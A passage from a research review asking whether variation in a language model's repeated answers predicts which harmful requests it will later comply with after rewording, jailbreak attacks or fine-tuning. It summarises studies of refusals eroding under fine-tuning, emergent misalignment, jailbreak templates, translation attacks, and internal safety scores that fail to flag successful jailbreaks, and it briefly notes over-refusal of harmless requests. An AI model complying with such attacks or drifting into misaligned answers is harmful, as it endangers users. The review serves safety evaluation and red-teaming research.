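The ranking by variance correctly identifies which prompts end up failing most, but it becomes unreliable if fine-tuning moves some margins much further than others. For example, a shift of 8 in the last prompt's margin would raise compliance from 0.09% to 73%, and no practical number of answers sampled before fine-tuning would predict the size of that shift.

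Harmless fine-tuning seems to act on something like the margin. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the internal signal for refusing remained after such fine-tuning, but the signal for complying rose earlier and higher, so the margin never became positive. Copying final-layer activations from the fine-tuned model into the original turned the original's margin negative. These results support the idea that training shifts the balance between refusing and complying, but they don't show that the shift is similar across prompts.

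#### The same training, different results

Chance in fine-tuning also affects how often a model complies with unsafe requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instruction data without any safety examples, using five seeds for each combination of model and data. They tested the fine-tuned models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Sampling noise alone would usually spread five such scores over less than 5 percentage points, so the training itself probably differed between seeds.

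Fraser and colleagues also tested a single fine-tuned model five times, which measures sampling noise without any difference in training. *SHARD* (2026) only resampled answers from fixed models, because retraining them from several seeds was too expensive, and warned that resampling doesn't replace retraining.

The seed affects some behaviours more than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied more between seeds than between any of the recipes it compared, but the model wrote its reasoning entirely in Greek with all three seeds. The paper didn't test safety, but its results are a reason to measure variation between runs for refusals instead of borrowing a figure from another task.

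#### Equal refusals that wear away at different rates

Two models can refuse at the same rate before further training and at very different rates afterwards. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six versions of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model. The versions differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining text, about 1% of the text the model had been trained on. All six then received the same instruction training, which included refusals. Afterwards, the refusal rates of the other five did not differ significantly from that of the version last trained on safety-related text.

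The researchers next gave every version the same preference training, aimed at helpfulness. The refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points in the version whose pretraining ended with web text, and by 24 in the version whose pretraining ended with safety-related text. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task produced a similar contrast, with drops of 17 and 6 points. However, the safety version also refused more harmless requests. Its advantage shrank to about half a point when the 500 million tokens came at the end of a much longer pretraining run, so it may not matter much for models with a normal amount of pretraining.

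The refusal rate after instruction training did not reveal this difference, but repeated sampling might have. Lu and colleagues used greedy decoding, and a greedy refusal shows only that the margin is above zero. The web version may have had smaller margins, which would have made its answers more variable at temperature 1. Or the two versions may have had equal margins, and the later training moved the web version's further. In a check with one seed, preference training changed the weights of the two versions by almost the same amount, which is compatible with either explanation.

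### Does variation beforehand predict which answers change?

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, come closest to a direct test. They looked for questions that the old version of a model answered correctly and the new version got wrong, mainly using five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

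The old model's confidence helped predict these reversals, but not reliably. The AUROC for predicting a reversal from the question's difficulty for the old model ranged from 0.44 to 0.84 across updates and benchmarks, and the link was weaker on harder tasks. Some of the low scores are also imprecise, because one programming test had only 10 to 17 reversals per update. Measures that compare the old and new models added useful information on harder mathematics and code, but a tester can compute them only once the new model exists.

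This is modestly encouraging for the proposal, since the better results show that confidence can carry information about a later set of weights. But Sheng and Lu measured confidence from token probabilities, took one greedy answer per question and tested correctness instead of refusals. A new release also changes far more about a model than a single round of fine-tuning does.

#### Narrow training that spreads unevenly

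Emergent misalignment provides a test more relevant to safety, because narrow harmful training affects some answers but not others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The models answered each of 168 questions outside those subjects eight times. The share of misaligned answers was 27% after training on medical advice, 35% after financial advice and 27% after sports advice.

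The same work compared the likelihood of a fixed misaligned answer with that of an aligned one, before and after fine-tuning. The misaligned answer became relatively more likely in at least 49 of 50 pairs for each model. The pairs came from the medical model's outputs, so the selection favoured this result. Still, it is consistent with fine-tuning shifting almost every pair towards the misaligned answer but reversing only some of the decisions.

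Sampling more answers to the same questions doesn't necessarily make the overall misalignment rate much more certain. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misalignment in 27.7% of 2,100 answers, with a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. If the answers were independent, the interval would extend only about 2 points either way. The extra width probably reflects differences between questions and between the three training seeds, which more answers from one model wouldn't reduce.

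Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, checked whether the spread of a model's answers before harmful fine-tuning was related to the spread afterwards. They sampled 50 or 100 answers to each question at temperature 1, and a judge scored each answer's harmlessness from 0 to 100. On two large sets of questions, the standard deviation of a question's scores before fine-tuning had an average correlation of about 0.2 with the standard deviation afterwards, so one explained only around 4% of the variation in the other. The correlation between a question's average scores before and after was about 0.3.

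That is discouraging, but the "before" model in this comparison was the raw pretrained model, not the chat model that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned. The instruction and safety training in between could have changed the spread a lot. They also didn't report whether the earlier spread predicted how much the average score fell, which the proposal depends on.

Another of their results suggests that some of the missing information is available before fine-tuning. A simple statistical model that used the network's internal response to each question explained 20–50% of the variation in later scores. This worked with either the pretrained or the chat model. A tester could evidently detect in advance that some questions were more exposed than others, but would need access to the network's internals and example scores from after fine-tuning to fit the statistical model. The content of the fine-tuning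 data also mattered, since the same chat model was weak on different questions after different narrow training.

No published experiment seems to have tested the claim directly on refusals. A direct test would measure how much a chat model's repeated answers to each harmful request vary, fine-tune the model with several seeds, and check whether the requests with more varied answers were the ones it stopped refusing.

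### What tipping-point theory requires

The comparison with power grids has a mathematical version in which rising variance is a warning sign of sudden change. A tipping point is a threshold at which a slow change in conditions causes an abrupt change of state, such as the collapse of an ecosystem. A system approaching a tipping point is like a ball in a bowl that is gradually flattening. As the bowl flattens, small random knocks move the ball further and it takes longer to roll back.

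For small displacements x, the motion follows

dx = −kx dt + σ dW

where k is the rate of recovery, σ is the strength of the noise and dW is a random knock. Over time the variance of x settles at σ²/(2k), so it grows without limit as k approaches zero. In the simplest model of a tipping point, a condition u rises towards a threshold at 0 and k = 2√(−u). Moving from u = −1 to u = −0.01 cuts k from 2 to 0.2 and multiplies the variance by ten. The theory calls this loss of recovery speed critical slowing down.

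The warning sign is an accelerating rise in variance as conditions change. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, measures the variance at up to 50 successive values of u and checks whether it accelerates as the theory predicts or rises in a straight line. In one simulated system, this method raised an alarm before the threshold in all 100 runs, although its estimates of where the threshold lay varied considerably. A rise alone isn't enough to signal a threshold, because the variance also climbs if the noise gradually gets stronger and no threshold is near.

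According to *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026), the warning signal, rising variance, may be weak or absent when a large random shock causes the transition, or when conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. Variance can even fall before a transition. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and colleagues, 2019) describes systems that are pulled back more strongly toward their current state, and stay within a narrower range around it, before they switch to another. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) examined a cloud-cover system in which variance rose for only one of the variables, and correlation between successive measurements, the other standard signal, never rose.

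Twenty answers to one prompt are independent draws from a model with fixed weights, so they don't form a series of this kind, and there is no recovery to slow down. Changing the sampling temperature changes the variance without bringing the model any closer to a threshold. The variance of a yes/no decision also can't grow without limit, since it never exceeds 0.25.

Comparing different prompts at one moment doesn't supply the missing series. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) deals with a similar problem in networks, where the variance between nodes mixes random fluctuation with permanent differences in their resting states. Likewise, answers to Larsen's copyright prompts varied more than answers to the self-harm prompts in a model whose weights weren't changing. In networks, measuring each node against its own earlier baseline improves the signal. The equivalent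 for a language model would be to follow each prompt across checkpoints.

### Following a model through training

If fine-tuning lowers a prompt's margin from 6 to 0 in steps of 1, compliance rises from 0.2% to 0.7%, 1.8%, 4.7%, 12%, 27% and then 50%. A tester who took 20 answers at each step would have a 62% chance of seeing at least one compliant answer at the 4.7% step, three steps before compliance reached 50%. This would be a useful warning, but the rising failure probability is enough to explain it, without a tipping point. The warning also depends on the margin falling gradually enough for the tester to take answers partway through.

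Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At regular checkpoints they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. Misalignment rose sharply as soon as the risky training began, which leaves little time for a warning. Sudden turns in the fine-tuned weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, didn't consistently match the model's behaviour. The apparent speed of recovery largely disappeared once the safe and risky answers were of similar length.

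Some measurements change as a safeguard fails. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), a Qwen model trained on mathematics mixed with harmful examples became less confident in the tokens it uses to refuse. Its safety rate fell at the same time, so the result doesn't establish that confidence falls first. Even a signal designed to give early warning may not do so on every model. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, detectors trained to anticipate repetitive loops usually fired before the loop on Apertus and Llama, but mostly after it had begun on Mistral.

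*Emergent Misalignment* found that in a Qwen model fine-tuned on misaligned medical data, invented facts became common before malicious answers did. This result comes from one model and one subject, and the early sign was a different kind of failure, not greater variation in the answers.

Older work on classifiers gives some reason to keep records from training. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) tried to prevent a new model from losing answers that its predecessor got right. Choosing between the two models worked better when the choice combined each model's final confidence with its average confidence over training than when it used either measure alone, so the training history held information that final confidence lacked. It is unknown whether the same is true of refusals, because none of these studies tracked how the variance of repeated refusals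 changed for each prompt during training.

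## Testing the warning against simpler predictors

To find out whether variation predicts these failures, researchers would have to measure it on a set of prompts, then check whether the model's answers to those prompts hold up under rewording, attack and further training. They would also need to compare it with simpler scores, since many of those probably predict later failure to some degree too. Variation is worth measuring only if it predicts better than those scores or takes less compute.

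### A study that could settle the question

A study of 1,000 plain harmful requests could go as follows:

1. Sample 20 answers to each request at the temperature users will get. Have a judge label them, and calculate the variation score and every rival score.
2. Publish the scores, the threshold for a warning and the definition of failure before altering any prompt.
3. Write ten paraphrases of each request, put it through five standard attacks, and sample five answers to each version.
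4. Fine-tune the model with three different seeds and sample the plain requests 20 times again on each result. Repeat this on the developer's next version when it comes out.
5. Have a different judge label all the later answers, and have people check a random share of them.
6. Measure how well each score ranked the requests by later failure, separately for paraphrases, attacks and new versions of the model.

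The test takes about 155,000 answers if it leaves out the developer's next version. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) reports spending about $1,000 on roughly 1.5 million calls to commercial and open models, with answers capped at 512 tokens. At that rate, the answers would cost about $100. Judging, fine-tuning and human checks would cost extra, and using a leading reasoning model would cost far more, but money is not the main obstacle.

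The second step matters because there are several ways to calculate variation and to count partial help. Researchers who chose among them after seeing the failures could probably find a combination that seemed to work.

The two stages need different judges because a shared judge's mistakes could by themselves create a link between variability and fragility. If the judge often mistakes cautious legal information for compliance, legal requests will look variable in the first stage and fragile in the second, even if the model's behaviour never changed. Such mistakes can be large. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a less widely spoken language. These succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a check for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a Qwen3 judge with a scoring guide. Of the 50 answers they reviewed from one model, 31 merely translated the request back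 into English.

Sampling several answers to each altered prompt also helps separate real differences between models from chance. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* compared which of 100 jailbreak prompts worked on three models. With one answer per prompt, the models' results differed on 64% of the prompts, when chance would have produced differences on about 54%. With five answers per prompt, they differed on 81%, compared with 29% expected by chance, which is much clearer evidence that the models have different weak points.

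Altered versions of one request tend to fail together, so they don't count as independent evidence. The same paper estimated that its 23 combinations of model, attack and judge, which drew on 200 requests, were equivalent to about 2.5 independent results. An analysis should therefore base its margins of error on the number of requests, not the number of answers.

### Comparing prompts with the same failure rate

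Prompts with more variable answers usually also fail more often without an attack, so variation could predict failure under attack without adding any information beyond the failure rate. To add information, it must still predict failure under attack among prompts with the same failure rate. The variance of yes/no labels can't do this because it depends only on the failure rate. For example, every prompt with 3 compliant answers out of 20 has an estimated variance of 0.1275. A measure can only add information if it uses something besides the number of failures, such as token probabilities or the content of the answers.

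A routine statistical analysis could easily make the variance look useful even though it adds no information beyond p. The variance, p(1−p), equals p − p², so adding it to a model that already includes p lets the model fit a curve instead of a straight line. If the true relationship is curved, the fit improves. Researchers can avoid this problem by treating each of the 21 possible failure counts as a separate group.

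Token entropy and the failure rate may both be noisy measures of how close the model is to complying. If so, entropy could improve the forecast just because two noisy measures are better than one, and a larger sample might improve it as much. Estimating p from another 100 answers per prompt would show how much of entropy's improvement remained.

#### Prompts that never failed

The prompts with no failures in the first stage are the most informative. Larsen's four models gave at least one compliant answer in 454 of 3,504 combinations of prompt and model. For half of those, Larsen estimates that someone repeating the prompt would need an average of two tries or fewer to get one. A forecast adds little for these prompts, since the model already complies with them as written.

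The other 87% had no compliant answers. If compliance counts as failure, neither the failure rate nor the variance can rank them. Many such prompts may still be fragile. Heverin started only from prompts that the models had refused, and for more than a quarter of them, the models complied with at least one of 25 variations. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Llama 3.1 8B gave no harmful answer to 95 of 100 plain requests, but 23 of those 95 succeeded inside a jailbreak template. Both experiments relied on a single answer to the plain prompt, so prompts that pass 20 times might be somewhat safer.

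Giving partly helpful answers their own label can distinguish some of the prompts in this group. A prompt with 20 refusals has a label entropy of zero, while one with 12 refusals and 8 partly helpful answers has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Finding that the second kind of prompt fails more often under attack would be useful. But with only two labels, the entropy depends entirely on the share of partly helpful answers, so it adds no information beyond a failure rate that counts those answers as failures.

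If 750 of the 1,000 prompts never failed in the first stage and a quarter of those failed later, there would be nearly 190 failures to predict. That would be enough to measure an AUROC of around 0.6 to within about 0.05. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* had only 23 failures, and its 95% interval ran from 0.13 to 0.40.

### What the rival predictors cost and found

| Predictor | What the tester needs | New answers |
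| --- | --- | --- |
| Variation or failure rate | Model outputs and a judge | 20 per prompt |
| Surface features | The prompt's text and earlier results to learn from | None |
| Single-pass refusal probability | Token probabilities | One step of computation per prompt |
| Small standard attack set | Five attacks and a judge | 5 per prompt |
| Behavioural geometry | Stored answers and test results from other models | 10 to 50 for the whole model |

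#### The failure rate

The failure rate can be calculated from the same answers as the variance, but precise estimates take many more than 20 answers. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) took 170 answers to each prompt from every model, spread over three temperatures. To save money, Broadwater's earlier-mentioned work on stress testing suggests stopping once the estimate settles. This is sensible for an average, but the estimate for a prompt with no failures seems settled from the start, so the rule would stop soonest on the prompts that most need further sampling.

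Another approach predicts the risk of a new prompt before anyone samples answers to it. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) estimates how many answers a model would give before the first unsafe one, then adjusts the estimate into a lower bound that should hold with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A low bound flags a prompt for stricter checks. However, the forecast only covers repeated attempts with the same wording.

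#### Surface features

Larsen's text features predicted which prompts would get unstable answers, so a study should check whether measuring variation improves on predictions of fragile alignment made from the prompt's text alone. The topic alone may predict a good deal, as it did in Heverin's experiment with altered requests. Comparing prompts within a topic would show whether variation improves on predictions made from a label such as "ransomware note".

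Word frequencies also have some predictive value. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, a word-frequency model predicted, with an AUROC of 0.65, which of 350 jailbreak prompts that weren't built from templates would work on Llama.

#### A small standard attack set

Maple and colleagues run each model on plain prompts and again under attack, then calculate a "Resilience Gap":

gap = share of acceptable answers to plain prompts − share under attack

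Across the eight models tested, the overall gap is about 7.6 percentage points. That figure describes a group of models, but a tester could use paired results in the same way to rank individual prompts. Trying five attacks once each takes a quarter as many answers as sampling the plain prompt 20 times. The attacks also change the prompt, so the result depends on the prompt's sensitivity as well as its margin.

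Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, provides a way to compare the value of such tests. Let q₁ be the chance that one attempt gets a harmful answer from a risky model, and q₀ the same chance for an acceptable one. If n independent attempts all fail, the odds that the model is risky change by a factor of

((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against risky models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. A single unsuccessful campaign then divides the odds that the model is risky by nine. If a risky model fails on 0.1% of plain prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%, about 4,400 clean answers have the same effect. A high success rate doesn't make an attack a good test, because an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model provides no evidence of which kind is being tested.

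Attack results depend on how the attacks are set up. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues found that rewriting the request beat a fictional-scenario attack by 32 percentage points. After they changed how many answers each method could use and how the rewriting search worked, rewriting trailed by 50 points. The study must therefore fix the number of attempts. It must also use different attacks to predict the outcome than to measure it, or the attack set would have an unfair advantage over the other scores.

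#### Single-pass refusal probability

A tester with access to token probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to begin its answer with a refusal. The tester might be able to use this probability to rank the prompts that never failed, since it separates a 99.9% chance of refusing from a 99.9999% chance. Detecting that difference by sampling would take an enormous number of answers.

However, the first word is an imperfect guide to the rest of the answer. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the first token as a stand-in for refusal, and tests this by measuring how often the model's answer to a successful jailbreak begins with the same word as its answer to the original prompt. This is rare for most kinds of jailbreak but very common for a few. A score could use several tokens instead. For example, *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive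 Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a baseline that adds up the probabilities at the first few positions and passes them to a classifier.

A model's internal states can also help predict whether a jailbreak will succeed. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), small classifiers that used the model's state at the end of the prompt did this with over 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The test attacks were of the same types as the training attacks. According to *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, such classifiers can do worse than guessing on new types.

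### Safety scores that rank attacks backwards

A score that detects harmful prompts before the model answers may still miss successful jailbreaks. The August 2026 paper *Measuring the Wrong Thing* tests this.

Its method, Active Attention Probing, inserts a short learned marker at a fixed place before the user's text. It measures the model's attention from the end of the prompt to this marker, and a classifier trained on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts turns the measurements into a score. Many earlier scores relied on measurements at places that depend on the prompt, so a jailbreak template could change them just by moving the text. A fixed marker makes the plain and disguised versions of a prompt easier to compare.

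The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each both plain and inside a jailbreak template. The score separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.94 for plain requests and 0.80 for those in the template. With the template, the share of harmful requests that got harmful answers rose from 5% to 27%.

Among the 100 disguised harmful requests, the score's AUROC for predicting success was 0.22, so successful attacks mostly scored lower than unsuccessful ones. A filter with a false alarm rate of about 5% blocked 42.5% of the attacks that would have failed anyway but only 14.8% of those that would have succeeded. Four other internal scores had AUROCs between 0.15 and 0.25. The result held after controlling for the plain request's score and whether that request had already succeeded.

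A score with an AUROC of 0.22 still has some information about success, since reversing it would give 0.78. But a tester couldn't rely on the reversed score everywhere, because the original AUROC was 0.49 on a Mistral model and 0.36 on the Llama jailbreaks that weren't built from templates.

When the researchers trained a classifier on the same internal measurements to predict whether attacks had succeeded, it reached an AUROC of 0.93. This fell to 0.88 on an unfamiliar family of templates and 0.73 on the jailbreaks without templates. The measurements therefore contain useful information before the model answers, but extracting it requires access to the weights and a collection of labelled attacks. The classifier also takes the finished jailbreak as input, whereas a forecast has to be made from the plain request.

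### Behavioural geometry

Behavioural geometry predicts how easy a model is to jailbreak by comparing its answers with those of models already tested. Helm and colleagues need stored answers from the earlier models, the attack success rate of each of those models, and a few answers from the new model.

They choose m test prompts, or probes, at random from a set of 2,622 and send each to the new model once. An embedding model converts every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a_j and b_j are the embeddings of two models' answers to probe j, the distance between the models is

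D = √( (1/m) Σ_j ‖a_j − b_j‖² )

A technique called multidimensional scaling then gives each model a position in an eight-dimensional space, so that the distances between positions match these values as closely as possible. Using the earlier models, Helm and colleagues learn how attack success depends on position, and they apply this to the new model. They also combine the prediction with a direct count:

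estimate = α × (share of the m probes that succeeded) + (1 − α) × (prediction from position)

The method learns the weight α from the earlier models. The direct count got an average weight of 17% with one probe and 84% with fifty, because a count is very noisy when there are few answers.

In the main test, Helm and colleagues randomly split 79 models 200 times into 50 to learn from and 29 to predict. One task was to identify the quarter of models that were easiest to jailbreak. They scored the predictions by average precision, where guessing would give about 0.25. With five probes, position alone scored 0.67 and a direct count scored 0.59. The combined estimate scored 0.84 with ten probes and 0.94 with fifty probes, about 2% of the full set.

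The combined estimate improves most on a direct count when the test is very small. It reduced the average error in the predicted success rate by 5.2 percentage points with five probes, 2.4 with ten and 0.3 with fifty. The Rasch model, a standard method from educational testing, estimates how hard each probe is and how prone each model is to fail. It beat position alone with ten or more probes. With five probes, combining all three methods gave an average error of 10.8 points, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model alone.

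Harmless probes worked about as well as a typical category of harmful probes. The method may therefore detect something general about how a model answers, and a tester might not need to send the model harmful requests.

Helm and colleagues also tested 100 versions of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Attack success ranged from 22% to 80% across them. The combined estimate's average precision rose from 0.62 with five probes to 0.73 with ten and 0.86 with fifty.

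These results are strong, but they have limitations. The main judge counted nearly any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, though a model judge gave similar rankings on a smaller set of prompts. Because the models were split at random, many test models had close relatives among the earlier ones. With five probes, the combined estimate still beat the average for the same provider, but a new generation of models could behave unlike any in the stored set. Building that set required about 215,000 answers.

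The method predicts an average for a whole model, so it can't identify which of the model's safeguards are weak. It also uses one answer per probe, so its success is not evidence about repeated answers. But it sets a demanding standard for comparing models by their average variance, because it uses only fifty answers, while collecting twenty answers to each of 1,000 prompts takes 20,000.

### What a warning would be worth

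The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts are fragile, and a warning based on variation gives these results:

| | Fragile | Robust | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the prompts the warning flags, 40% are fragile, compared with 10% of prompts picked at random. It misses 40 fragile prompts. The 40% figure depends heavily on how common fragile prompts are. If only 10 of the 1,000 prompts were fragile, and the warning caught fragile prompts and wrongly flagged robust ones at the same rates, it would catch 6 fragile prompts and wrongly flag 99 robust ones. Only about 6% of the flagged prompts would then be fragile.

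#### Choosing what to test closely

The warning requires 20 answers per prompt, or 20,000 in total. Suppose closer testing takes 200 answers per prompt and finds every fragile prompt it covers. Testing the 150 flagged prompts brings the total to 50,000 answers and finds 60 fragile prompts. Without the warning, 50,000 answers would be enough to test 250 random prompts closely and find about 25 fragile ones.

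With these numbers, the warning reduces the total number of answers needed only if closer testing takes more than about 44 answers per prompt. Running a set of five attacks on all 1,000 prompts would take 5,000 answers, so it would make little sense to generate 20,000 answers to choose which prompts to attack. If human experts do the closer testing, their time probably costs far more than the sampling, and a warning of this quality would be well worth having. It would also be worth using if the tester had already collected the 20 answers per prompt to estimate failure rates.

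False warnings do little harm if they only lead to more testing, but they can hurt users if the developer responds by making the model more cautious. In one experiment by Helm and colleagues, adding an example refusal before each prompt reduced the share of harmless requests that models answered from 73% to 41%.

#### Why a low score can't clear a model

In the example, 60% of fragile prompts and 10% of robust ones get a flag, so a flag multiplies the odds that a prompt is fragile by six. Without a flag, the odds fall only to 0.44 times their original value (40% divided by 90%). Overall, 10% of prompts are fragile, compared with 4.7% of those without a flag. An attacker who tried 15 unflagged prompts at random would have about an even chance of finding at least one fragile prompt.

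Clean answers are sometimes strong evidence. By Kaur's formula, 520 of them reduce the odds that a model fails 1% of the time, rather than 0.5%, to about 7% of their previous value. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds fall only to 77% of their previous value. Clean answers are also evidence only about the kind of failure that the test could have produced. If a fragile model and a robust one give the same answers to plain prompts, then q₁ equals q₀, and no number of clean answers changes the odds. Low variance on plain prompts therefore can't rule out a weakness that appears only after a change in wording or training.

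A threshold also tends to transfer badly to new prompts. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* set one to flag about 1% of harmless prompts. On a different collection, that threshold caught only 3% of harmful prompts, while one chosen for that collection would have caught 25%. The score still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones fairly well there, with an AUROC of 0.85. A developer who wants to clear a model needs a threshold, but testers can work without one if they start with the highest-ranked prompts and continue until their budget runs out.

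Testers can estimate how many fragile prompts a warning misses by also testing some of the prompts it didn't flag. In the invented example, testing 50 of these more closely would take 10,000 more answers and find about two fragile prompts.
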